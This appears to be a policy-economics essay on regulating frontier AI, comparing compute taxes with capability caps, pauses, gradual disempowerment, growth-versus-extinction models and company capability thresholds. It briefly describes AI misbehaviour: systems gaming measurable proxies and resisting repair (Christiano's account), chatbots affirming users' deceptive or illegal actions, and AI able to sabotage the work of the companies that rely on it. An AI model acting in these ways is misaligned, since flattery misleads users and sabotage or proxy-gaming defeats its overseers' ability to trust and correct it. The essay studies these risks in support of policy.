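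The same reasoning affects when to pause, because a pause stops step hazard but not state hazard. With safety research at its usual level, an extra month of delay reduces total hazard near the start but increases it after about month 16, because by then the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains to benefit from the delay. Pausing later can be better than pausing immediately if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge loses its value as models change. When Gan assumed that productivity tripled over the period and half of the early knowledge was lost, the best time to start a 12-month pause moved from the beginning to month 9.

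Limiting capability research to a share of computing power slows progress less than the size of the cut suggests, because total computing power keeps growing. Gan (2026) calculates in a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, that halving the share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22. In that paper, three companies racing for commercial leadership finish in 18 months. A single rule that bound all three and served their joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the risk from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

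### What customers give up

A regulator might want to promise both to keep hazard under the ceiling and to delay each level of capability by at most 12 months, so that a rival country cannot overtake. Gan shows that no rule can do both if the productivity of safety research is less than 57 percent of the fitted rate, because there would not be enough time to build the knowledge needed for the final model.

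One plan that can work is for a company to put all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months, then follow the full-speed path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the research on that path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go into more safety research.

This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted rate, and at that rate it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Over five years, customers lose 13 percent of the value that AI services would have given them at full speed. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted rate, 7.5 months of learning is enough. Customers then lose 4.1 percent over five years, and the risk is again about 8 percent.

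These losses look small mainly because they are measured over five years. Under the 13 percent plan, customers get no services for the first 30 months. Under the plan with the smaller loss, they lose about half the value of the first two years. Most of the total value comes in the later years because computing power keeps growing and AI has by then reached the top of the scale. If the takeoff period lasted 36 months, the losses would be 43 and 6.1 percent. Gan also leaves out the chance that a catastrophe ends the services. Including it would reduce the value of going at full speed.

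### Smooth in capability, abrupt in time

In Gan's scenario, expected harm rises smoothly with capability but abruptly in calendar time. The rise over time matters more for a rule that a government cannot revise quickly, because it determines how much of the damage curve the rule has to cover before the next revision. Carbon is easier to regulate in this respect, since several years of emissions barely change the stock in the atmosphere. In Gan's scenario, a rule adopted in month 6 and fixed for a year has to cover capabilities from 0.10 to 1, which is almost the whole scale.

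Extrapolating from past experience would underestimate the hazard rate that year. In the model, the rate rises 3.4-fold between months 6 and 12, from about 0.010 to 0.035 a month. A regulator that expected the same growth over the next six months would predict a rate of 0.12 at month 18, a tenth of the model's 1.20.

How quickly a government's rule goes out of date depends partly on the unit it is written in. If both were set to match expected harm in month 6, a charge per unit of capability would still be about half the right amount at the end, while a charge per month of development would be about a thirtieth. A limit on computing power is especially vulnerable, because a software explosion would raise capability on the chips developers already have.

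Waiting for a warning is also risky. At full speed, the hazard first exceeds Gan's ceiling just after month 13. A regulator that started drafting a stricter rule then would have less than five months to put it into force, with about 57 of the 75 percentage points of risk still to come.

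## Harm that builds up gradually

Some researchers expect the worst harm from AI to come from small losses that add up as people hand over more of their work and decisions, without any distinct event such as an epidemic or an AI takeover. If each increase in capability adds about the same amount to these losses, marginal damage is flat and a tax works better than a cap.

### Three accounts of slow loss

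*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, an uncontrollable superintelligent system typically causes the ruin in one abrupt event. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate.

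A story set in 2040 illustrates the accumulative hypothesis. It assumes that by then, faked content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments monitor their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people trust each other too little to mount a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars. The harm in the story could occur without any especially capable system. It depends mostly on how widely and for how long people use AI, because each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next.

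*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without any triggering event. It argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people. The paper reports that labour has received around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

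AI could gradually end the dependence of firms and governments on people. Firms that let AI make decisions would outcompete firms that keep people in charge, so workers would lose income and, as consumers, influence over what the economy produces. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to heed citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders. Each loss would also make the others harder to remedy. For example, if a government supported people who had lost their wages, they would be relying on a state that no longer needed them. People might stay rich but lose their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy. These losses depend on how capable AI is as well as how much it is used, since employers will not replace most workers until AI competes with them at almost everything.

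Paul Christiano described a similar decline in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure. A police force might use it to reduce complaints, at first by policing better and later by suppressing the complaints. People notice and choose a better measure. As society grows more complex, they need AI to choose the measures too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Eventually the systems resist large-scale repairs, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Because people do get richer for a while, there may be no moment at which they agree that something has gone wrong. In this account, harm grows with the gap between what AI can optimise and what people can check. The gap widens as AI becomes more capable, but the damage takes years of use to build up.

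### How fast institutions take up AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions limit how fast AI's effects can build up. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. New methods have to become products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. In his slides on the argument, Narayanan compares this process with the electrification of factories and expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts, because an AI system's power depends on what people allow it to do.

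In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day, but use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. When a developer can end a delay in adoption by changing a default setting, that delay is a much weaker barrier than one that takes a new law to remove.

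Slow adoption also does not protect against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026) that an attacker can skip the slow work of changing an organisation. They have also conceded that self-improving AI could bring some discontinuities. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, adds that impacts may be gradual only at first.

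Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to have strong business reasons to supervise their AI, while Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that supervise closely to lose to competitors that don't. Each could be right about a different kind of harm. Firms have a financial reason to check whether their AI is losing money or injuring customers who can sue. They have no such reason to prevent workers as a group from losing political influence, because that loss doesn't cost any firm money. Business incentives therefore protect least against the harms described in accounts of gradual risk.

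### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

National figures show no mass displacement of workers. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who found US unemployment below 5 percent, average economic growth, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed exposed to automation. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse, but they would not reveal a slow loss or one confined to a small group.

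Rising wages are not much reassurance either. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse shortly before it can do them all. Its early years would look like the figures Thompson cites. The model also gives a reason to doubt that gradual automation adds about the same harm at each step, since further automation first helps workers and then hurts them badly within a short stretch.

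The evidence on dependence is mostly about how chatbots behave. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a comparison in which 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, including when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. The comparison did not measure what users did afterwards. The same paper treats harm to learning as an inference from a single early study, and notes that current evidence does not show long-term decline from AI use. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites mounting evidence that AI pushes people towards the same ideas and forms of expression, but the further claim that people will contribute less to shared knowledge is speculation.

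Some models connect dependence on AI to a collapse. In one run of the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people's own abilities decline gradually and level off at about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model's main parameter rises from 0.85 to 0.90, abilities fall rapidly to about 0.10. The model's empirical support is a partial fit to the decline in average mathematics scores across OECD countries between 2003 and 2022. Chatbots cannot have caused that decline, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

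Together, these findings are some evidence of gradual harm, but very weak evidence that it can build up to a catastrophe. Nobody has measured a loss that accumulates and cannot be reversed, so the claim that flattering advice or lost jobs could lead to institutions that no longer serve people is supported only by argument.

### Constant additions and a late jump

If marginal damage were flat, a tax would be the better choice, but all three accounts end in a loss that people cannot undo. Such damage accumulates, and accumulated damage can reach a tipping point.

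Suppose each unit of capability in use for a year adds one unit of damage to a country's institutions, and this damage never heals. Society loses no money until the total damage reaches 100 units, when the institutions fail and it loses $1 trillion. With 5 units of capability in use, the total reaches 100 after 20 years. A graph of the losses would show zero for those 20 years and then a jump, even though the damage grew by the same amount each year.

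The regulator sets a rule for one year at a time, aims at 5 units a year, and plans to stop at 100. Under a cap, each year adds 5 units. Under a tax, it adds 3 or 7, depending on how valuable AI proves to be that year. An extra 2 units in an early year do no harm if the n years that remain each add 2/n units less. Making up the difference in this way costs slightly more than the units were expected to be worth, because the marginal cost of restraint rises. The effect is the same as if marginal damage in the current year had a slope of

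b = c/n

The table applies this with c at 1 and a shock variance of 4, as in the earlier examples.

| Year | Stock at the start | Years left to adjust | Stock after a year under the tax | Tax's advantage that year (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19 | 3 or 7 | +1.9 |
| 11 | 50 | 9 | 53 or 57 | +1.8 |
| 19 | 90 | 1 | 93 or 97 | 0 |
| 20 | 95 | 0 | 98 or 102 | −498 |

For most of the period, marginal damage within a single year is nearly flat, and the tax is better. In the last year, marginal damage jumps in a step, and the tax has an even chance of causing the whole loss. The best plan is to tax for the first 18 years, which gains about 31 billion dollars over a cap, and switch to a cap for the last year. A government that revises its rule only every five years has to switch sooner, in year 16, because under a tax a surprise that lasts all five years would take the stock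 from 75 to either 90 or 110.

This plan requires knowing where the tipping point is. If its location is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 units, expected harm again rises gradually rather than in a step. In that case b never exceeds about 0.27, and the tax is better in every year. If the loss is $10,000 billion, b reaches a maximum of 2.7, and a cap is better in the years when b is above 1.

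Institutions also repair themselves. If they repair 10 percent of the stock of damage each year, additions of 9 a year never take it past 90, but additions of 11 take it past 100 in the 23rd year. Long-run harm therefore jumps when the yearly rate passes 10, even though no single year's addition matters much. If repair falls to 8 percent, even additions of 9 a year take the stock past 100, in the 27th year. Kasirzadeh expects repair to weaken as damage accumulates, but leaves open where the critical levels lie. Several institutions could also fail together. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes how the collapse of one system can spread down a chain when each of the others is already near its own threshold.

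Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. count only the feedback that makes things worse. People also organise, resist and change laws, which in the example would raise the rate of repair. Such resistance may be sudden. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before it arrives.

Whether a tipping point exists can depend on how people respond to AI. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes a model in which doctors add a little to shared medical knowledge when they work through difficult cases. Good AI advice reduces that effort, so the shared knowledge shrinks and the AI that draws on it becomes less reliable. The knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. Professional norms or curiosity can keep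 them working hard enough to prevent it. Researchers could measure how much people cut their effort long before any collapse, so this is more useful to track than the distance to an unknown tipping point.

The case for a tax in the early years also assumes that a later government can still tighten the rule. This assumption is less safe for AI than for climate policy, because AI companies with growing wealth and influence might block a higher tax on AI, whereas carbon in the air does not stop a parliament from raising a carbon tax. If the government loses the power to tighten its rule once the stock passes 70, then 70 becomes the effective limit, and the regulator needs the cap six years earlier. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* lists as an open question the level of market concentration at which political capture becomes self-reinforcing. Governments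 may also fail to act in time because visible crises draw their attention away from slow erosion, as *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns.

### Frontier capability or extent of use

The example counted capability in use, but frontier capability can rise even if few people use the newest systems. Suppose yearly harm is proportional to the capability of the AI people use, multiplied by the share of people who rely on it. If the frontier stopped moving and reliance rose from 10 to 50 percent, harm would rise fivefold, and a cap on the frontier would not prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly places much of the management of gradual risks downstream, in how society adopts AI and provides for people who lose their work.

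For gradual harm, frontier capability is a precursor, as training compute is for misuse. Harm plotted against frontier capability could therefore look flat only because few people had adopted the newest systems yet. When fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose a reasoning model on a given day, the harm those models were doing was weak evidence of how much they would do once most people relied on them.

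Frontier capability still matters because it limits how far use can spread. For example, employers can replace most workers only once AI can do most of the work. If the share of people who rely on AI grows in proportion to its capability, harm grows with the square of capability, so doubling capability quadruples the harm. Marginal damage then rises steadily with capability, after a delay that depends on how fast people adopt new systems. During that delay, a regulator can still limit use directly by charging for it or restricting it where the loss of human judgement would be hardest to reverse, as in policing.

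## What it costs to forgo capability

When a government holds AI below the level developers would choose, people lose services they would have used and discoveries that better systems would have helped make. Some of those discoveries would have saved lives. These losses all count towards the marginal cost of restraint, whose slope, c, is hard to estimate because most of the value lies in systems that nobody has built yet. Gan estimates that with a delay of up to a year, customers would lose 4 to 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, but this does not include the value of lost discoveries.

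### Lost profit and lost value

Developers respond to their own lost profit, which can differ widely from society's loss. If a hospital would pay $1 million for a system that saves it $5 million, restraint that prevents the sale costs the developer at most $1 million and the hospital $4 million. A developer's loss can also exceed society's. If a developer forgoes a model nearly identical to a rival's, it loses the fees of the customers it would have won, but the rival keeps those fees and the customers are hardly worse off.

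A constant gap between private and social value does not affect the choice between a tax and a cap, because the regulator can adjust the tax to allow for it. A gap that changes with capability does. Suppose the value that developers collect from each further unit falls with slope c, and the value that goes to other people falls with slope h. Developers facing a tax still move capability by u/c after a shock of u, but society's marginal value now falls by c + h per unit. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

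the tax's advantage over the cap = s²(c − b − h)/(2c²)

When c is 2, b is 1 and the shock variance is 4, the tax is better than the cap by 0.5 billion dollars if h is 0. The two are equal if h is 1, and the cap is better by 0.5 billion dollars if h is 2. Benefits to others that shrink as capability grows therefore weaken the case for a tax, just as rising damage does. If those benefits grow with capability, h is negative and they strengthen the case.

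### Value that rises with capability

The marginal cost of restraint rises steeply when a few uses account for most of AI's value. If customers mainly want AI to write routine software, a system that does this reliably is worth a great deal, and a better one adds little. Restraint then costs almost nothing until it begins to make AI less reliable at that work. The marginal cost stays flat if each improvement makes about as much valuable work possible as the last. In that case, a small error in setting a tax causes a large change in capability.

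Each additional unit of capability can also be worth more than the last. If AI does AI research and the returns to research are above one, each improvement makes the next one easier, so the further a developer has gone, the more it gives up by stopping. In a race where most customers go to the best model, the step that takes a developer past its rival is worth far more to it than the earlier steps.

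In that case, no middle level of capability is stable under a flat tax. Suppose each unit of capability is worth 1 billion dollars more than the one before, and the regulator sets the tax equal to the expected value of a unit at the target. If capability turns out to be worth slightly more than expected, developers will pay for the next unit, and because each further unit is worth even more, they will continue until something other than the tax stops them. If capability turns out to be worth slightly less, they will give up one unit after another in the same way.

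If b is 3, shocks are plus or minus 2, and capability can move at most 5 units from the target before the rule comes up for revision, the flat tax does worse than a cap by $15 billion on average. A tax that rises with marginal damage still works because the charge rises faster than the value does, and it beats the cap by $1 billion.

If marginal damage rises more slowly than value, stopping in the middle is wrong for society too. With b at 0.5, the best outcome is to go 5 units up after a good surprise and 5 units down after a bad one. A flat tax at the right level achieves this and beats the best cap by 10 billion dollars. The outcome is the same if the tax is up to 2 billion dollars per unit too low, but if it is 3 billion too low, developers go to the top in every case and the tax loses its whole advantage over the cap.

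In the race, unlike in self-accelerating research, much of the winner's gain comes at the loser's expense, so society does not lose that part when both developers stop. A cap that binds both also leaves their order unchanged, so each gives up less than it would by stopping alone.

### What faster growth is worth

Economists have mostly studied the value of advanced AI through its effect on economic growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents a simple model in which society can run an AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by g and brings a chance δ of human extinction. The best time to stop is when a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, a ratio of about 6. This ratio rises as people get richer and have more to lose.

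How fast the ratio rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling anyone's consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is 2, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Jones sets g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, so society should continue until the ratio reaches 10. With γ at 1, that takes 40 years, multiplies consumption by 55 and brings a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, it takes 4.5 years and brings a 4 percent risk. If δ is 2 percent, the limit is 5, and society should not start.

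This model does give a slope, but per year of use rather than per unit of capability. For the survivors, each further year of growth adds the same welfare as the last if γ is 1, about 10 percent less if γ is 2, and 18 percent less if γ is 3. Because the yearly gain stays constant when γ is 1, the best period of use is more sensitive to δ in that case. Raising δ from 1 to 1.25 percent shortens it by 20 years if γ is 1, but by only 2 years if γ is 2. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration, and no one knows the true value to within 25 percent.

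Jones uses the richer model only to find the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking for faster growth. The same equations can also be used to calculate how the value of growth changes as growth rises. The table applies them to growth that rises in equal steps from 2 percent, the rate Jones assumes without AI, and gives the value of each step in years of present consumption per person.

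| Annual growth rises from | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 50 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 4% to 6% | 50 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 6% to 8% | 50 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 8% to 10% | 50 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 10% to infinite | unlimited | 28.6 | 8.3 | 2.3 |

When γ is 2, 10 percent growth brings two-thirds of the gain that infinite consumption would. Society should accept a 4.9 percent risk of extinction for 10 percent growth and only 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity", the point at which growth becomes infinite.

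Self-accelerating research does not necessarily reverse this decline. Suppose three successive units of capability add 2, 4 and 8 percentage points to growth. They are worth 50, 100 and 200 years of consumption if γ is 1, but 8.3, 6.7 and 4.4 years if γ is 2, because people then become satiated faster than growth accelerates. Developers count revenue rather than welfare, so they may see the value of each unit rising even when its value to society is falling.

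Extra years of life do not lose value as people gain more of them, the way extra goods do. If AI also halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. The first cut of a quarter of a percentage point is worth 50 years of consumption and the second is worth 66, partly because Jones assumes that births continue at the same rate, so fewer deaths also make the population grow faster. Whether c is steep or flat could therefore depend on whether further capability mostly brings more goods or mostly cures diseases.

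### A much lower tolerance for risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far more cautious results from similar assumptions. In their main case, γ is 1.5, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent, and people discount the future by 3 percent a year. Under these assumptions, society should build transformative AI (AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people) only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent.

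They also consider hazards that grow with consumption. If the yearly hazard levels off, society should accept AI only if it does so at or below about 0.0088 percent. If the hazard keeps rising, they conclude that society should never build AI, and their program could not find any tolerable link between consumption and danger. But "never" overstates the difference between the two cases. A rough calculation from their equations allows a hazard that starts at about 0.004 percent a year, about half the other limit, and rises slowly.

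Growiec and Prettner's results differ from Jones's mostly because they place a much higher value on life. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This puts utility so close to its ceiling that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. With Jones's value of 6, the same calculation would allow a one-off risk of about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. The paper is therefore weak evidence that society should refuse small risks for large gains in growth.

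Growiec and Prettner's framework gives the acceptable risk at each growth rate, but they say it cannot find the best rate. The shape of the curve relating risk to growth does not depend on the disputed value of life. Raising growth from 5 to 10 percent increases the acceptable risk from 0.11 to 0.18 percent, while raising it from 30 to 40 percent adds less than 0.02 percentage points. The value of faster growth falls steeply here, as in Jones's table, because γ is above 1.

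### The price of waiting

Restraint often means reaching a level of capability later instead of never. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want AI that far exceeds human ability, considering only their own interests. Without it, they have about 40 years left on average. If it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone were below 97.1 percent. If it increased the average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33.3 percent.

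These limits are levels of risk, calculated as if a 97 percent chance that everybody dies were no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people. Jones's models make the same assumption, but Jones notes that many people regard extinction as worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

Bostrom's timing model comes closer to giving a slope. In the model, people who would have benefited die during each year of waiting, while safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed proportion. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. That takes 8 months from a starting risk of 20 percent and 9.4 years from 50 percent. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, the delays lengthen to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

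The model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, so about the same share of the people still alive dies in each year of delay. This overstates deaths over the next few years, because most people who will die within 40 years will not die soon. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, a third of the rate in the model. With death rates close to the real ones and a starting risk of 20 percent, the same calculation gives an optimal wait of about ten years instead of eight months.

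The loss from a delay also depends on when it comes. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a dangerous system to study, before they release it. In many of the cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In results from corrected code dated August 2025, a pause was also best in some cases.

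*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a new technology whose dangers become clearer with time. Both the technology's output and the damage it could do grow with its productivity. In the paper's example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and people discount the future by 4 percent. There is a 20 percent chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, and half of the sectors using it then could not switch back. The damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under the best plan, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

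Faster progress is a reason for slower adoption. It makes a future disaster larger, and it means a short delay gives up a smaller share of the technology's total value, because more of that value lies in the distant future. The first year accounts for 1.4 percent of the technology's total discounted output at the slower rate of progress and only 0.2 percent at the faster one. The result reverses for sectors where the technology would still produce more than it destroys, since society would want to use it there in the long run.

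Acemoglu and Lensman's model includes slopes for both forgone benefits and damage, but they chose these slopes instead of measuring them. In their example, every sector gives up the same gain by not switching to the technology, while damage rises from the safest sector to the most harmful. The model also varies the share of the economy that uses the technology, not the capability of the best systems.

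Firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage, and the corrective tax has to cover the rest, including the harm that continues after a disaster. In a sector where the damage would be three times output and the firm would bear a little over half of it, the right initial tax is about 45 percent of the sector's output if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and more than 300 percent if it improves by 3.8 percent. A single tax for all sectors delays adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first. For instance, if social media companies profit from disinformation that damages democracy, they may adopt first when they should adopt last. A temporary ban in the most harmful sectors can correct the order, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that combining it with a tax works better than either alone.

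### How steep the cost might be

Market prices could in principle provide estimates of what these models assume. The extra amount customers pay for the newest AI model over one from six months earlier shows roughly how much they value half a year of progress. One such price gap gives only the height of the curve, and estimating its slope requires at least two. If customers paid $10 for a task with a year-old model, $16 with a six-month-old one and $20 with the newest, the first half-year of progress would be worth $6 to them and the second only $4.

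Even good price data would be an imperfect measure of what people lose by forgoing capability. Competition pushes prices towards the cost of running a model, so the price gap between two models may reflect their chip use more than their usefulness. Many customers would pay more than they do. Others buy the best model only because their competitors have it, and would lose little if nobody could buy it. Prices also leave out the lives saved by research whose results anyone can use.

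Jones's table gives a rough bound without price data. When γ is 2, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to losing about 3.3 years of consumption per person. The first step in the table is worth 4.2 more years of consumption than the second. Marginal damage is therefore steeper than the marginal cost of restraint if the second step adds at least 1.3 percentage points more extinction risk than the first. For the last two finite steps, a difference of about 0.25 points is enough.

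How much more risk each step must add than the one before, for a cap to be better, depends heavily on γ. When γ is 1.5, the difference must be 1.9 points for the early steps and 0.5 for the late ones. When γ is 3, it must be about 0.6 and 0.1. When γ is 1, the cost is flat, so any increase in the added risk is enough to favor a cap. If medical gains or self-accelerating research make the value rise, a cap can be better even when the added risk does not grow. The bounds on c therefore run from below zero to a slope that only a sharply rising risk would exceed. On Gan's curve, each tenth of the capability scale adds about 0.7 points more risk than the one before. That would fall within this range if each tenth corresponded to one of these steps in growth, but nobody has established how growth depends on capability.

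Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and asks what safety work is worth. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That figure is also the upper limit on the value of capability worth giving up to remove the same risk. It doesn't show how the cost of restraint changes as restraint increases. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

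Jones also calculates that the best level of spending on safety is 15.8 percent of output a year for ten years. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent, although the best level is zero in a third of them. These shares do not fit the paper's other figures. In the main case, spending a whole year's output, about $85,000 per person, would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, a reduction worth only $25,000. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a benefit measured in single years. The $100,000 figure is safer to use because it does not depend on this step.

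### When a rival continues

How much is lost by holding back also depends on whether other developers do the same. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of a rival and stops for a year, while the rival continues at the same pace. The best available systems stop improving for six months, until the rival catches up. Customers can then switch to the rival's systems, so they lose six months of progress rather than twelve. The developer loses much more, since it ends the year six months behind the rival.

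The benefit of restraint also shrinks. The second half of the pause does not reduce frontier capability, and if the rival is less careful, the pause may increase expected harm. Stopping for exactly six months would have delayed the frontier just as long without the developer falling behind. A developer pausing alone therefore has a strong reason to stop only as long as its lead lasts, even if a longer pause that bound everyone would be worthwhile.

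A country that acts alone faces the same problem. Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) argues that an American tax on computing power would send training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else electricity is cheap and taxes are low, so the United States would lose the investment while frontier capability rose much as before. Bostrom thinks competition leaves little room to change when the most powerful systems arrive, but that company leaders or governments may be able to choose a pause before release. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

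### Benefits to others

Computing power may also benefit people other than its buyer. Economic Forces describes two such benefits: chipmakers learn from each generation of chips how to make the next one cheaper, and people in other industries build on a general-purpose technology in ways its makers never foresaw. If these benefits exceed the harm, the right corrective policy is a subsidy rather than a tax. The article notes that Nvidia may already collect most of the gains from making better chips, which would weaken the case for a subsidy.

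In the opening example, if each unit brought others 4 billion dollars in benefits, the right tax would fall from 10 billion to 6 billion and the best level would rise from 15 to 17. These benefits would not change the choice between a tax and a cap, because they are the same for every unit. Learning in chipmaking probably slows as the technology matures, which would make h positive and favour a cap. But new uses may multiply as AI improves, which would make h negative and favour a tax.

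Economic Forces also objects that computing power is an input to almost everything, including drug discovery and weather forecasting, so a tax on it raises costs throughout the economy. The economic result behind this objection applies to taxes meant to raise money, not taxes meant to correct a harm. A cap would also raise costs, since scarcity would increase the price of computing power by as much as an equivalent tax.

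## What existing and proposed AI limits assume

Pizer inferred that people who want stable carbon emissions must believe in a sharp climate threshold, because only such a threshold would justify that policy in his model. The same inference works for AI, since each rule is the right choice only for some shapes of the damage curve. It shows what beliefs about damage would justify a rule, but a company or government that favors the rule may not hold them, because it may have other reasons, such as ease of enforcement.

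### The levels companies have set

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of adding safeguards whenever a model reached certain capability levels. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). These frameworks are voluntary, and a company can go past a level once its safeguards are ready.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as amplifying existing ways to cause severe harm, and Critical capability as opening up new ones. The expected harm from a new kind of attack starts from zero at the Critical level, so total expected harm rises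 more steeply from that point. It would jump only if the new kind of attack were likely to succeed as soon as it became possible.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. One covers AI that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that can replace the few hundred specialists who could design new ones. A third covers AI that companies rely on so heavily that it could sabotage their work and make a later catastrophe much more likely. The last covers AI that automates the research of large, top-tier teams.

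Expected harm would probably rise faster at some of these thresholds than at others. AI that helps people with basic training enlarges the pool of possible attackers, and Righetti's estimates suggest that expected harm grows gradually as a result. AI that replaces specialists removes what Anthropic considers the main barrier to new weapons, so harm could rise steeply at that point if the other barriers are already low.

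The research threshold comes closest to a test for a jump. A model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. It also counts as crossed if progress doubles in speed, AI is plausibly a large part of the reason, and progress looks likely to speed up further. Doubling is a demanding standard. If more chips and better methods normally multiply effective training compute by nine in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81.

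In July, Anthropic decided that steady progress would not count as meeting the threshold, even if progress would have slowed without AI. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's October estimate shows why, since its range for Anthropic's speedup included values both below and above a doubling.

Companies increasingly rely on judgment to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between tested models and a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped that figure because it could not predict confidently how large the buffer should be, and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Any limit near an uncertain threshold needs a buffer, but a company can't choose the buffer's size well without knowing how uncertain the threshold is.

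The companies also judge their own models. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that no outside group tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, although several tested it for biological and computer security risks.

### Acting before the answer is clear

Anthropic switched on stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 as a precaution. It describes biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials have not settled the matter, partly because stronger models exist by the time the trials end.

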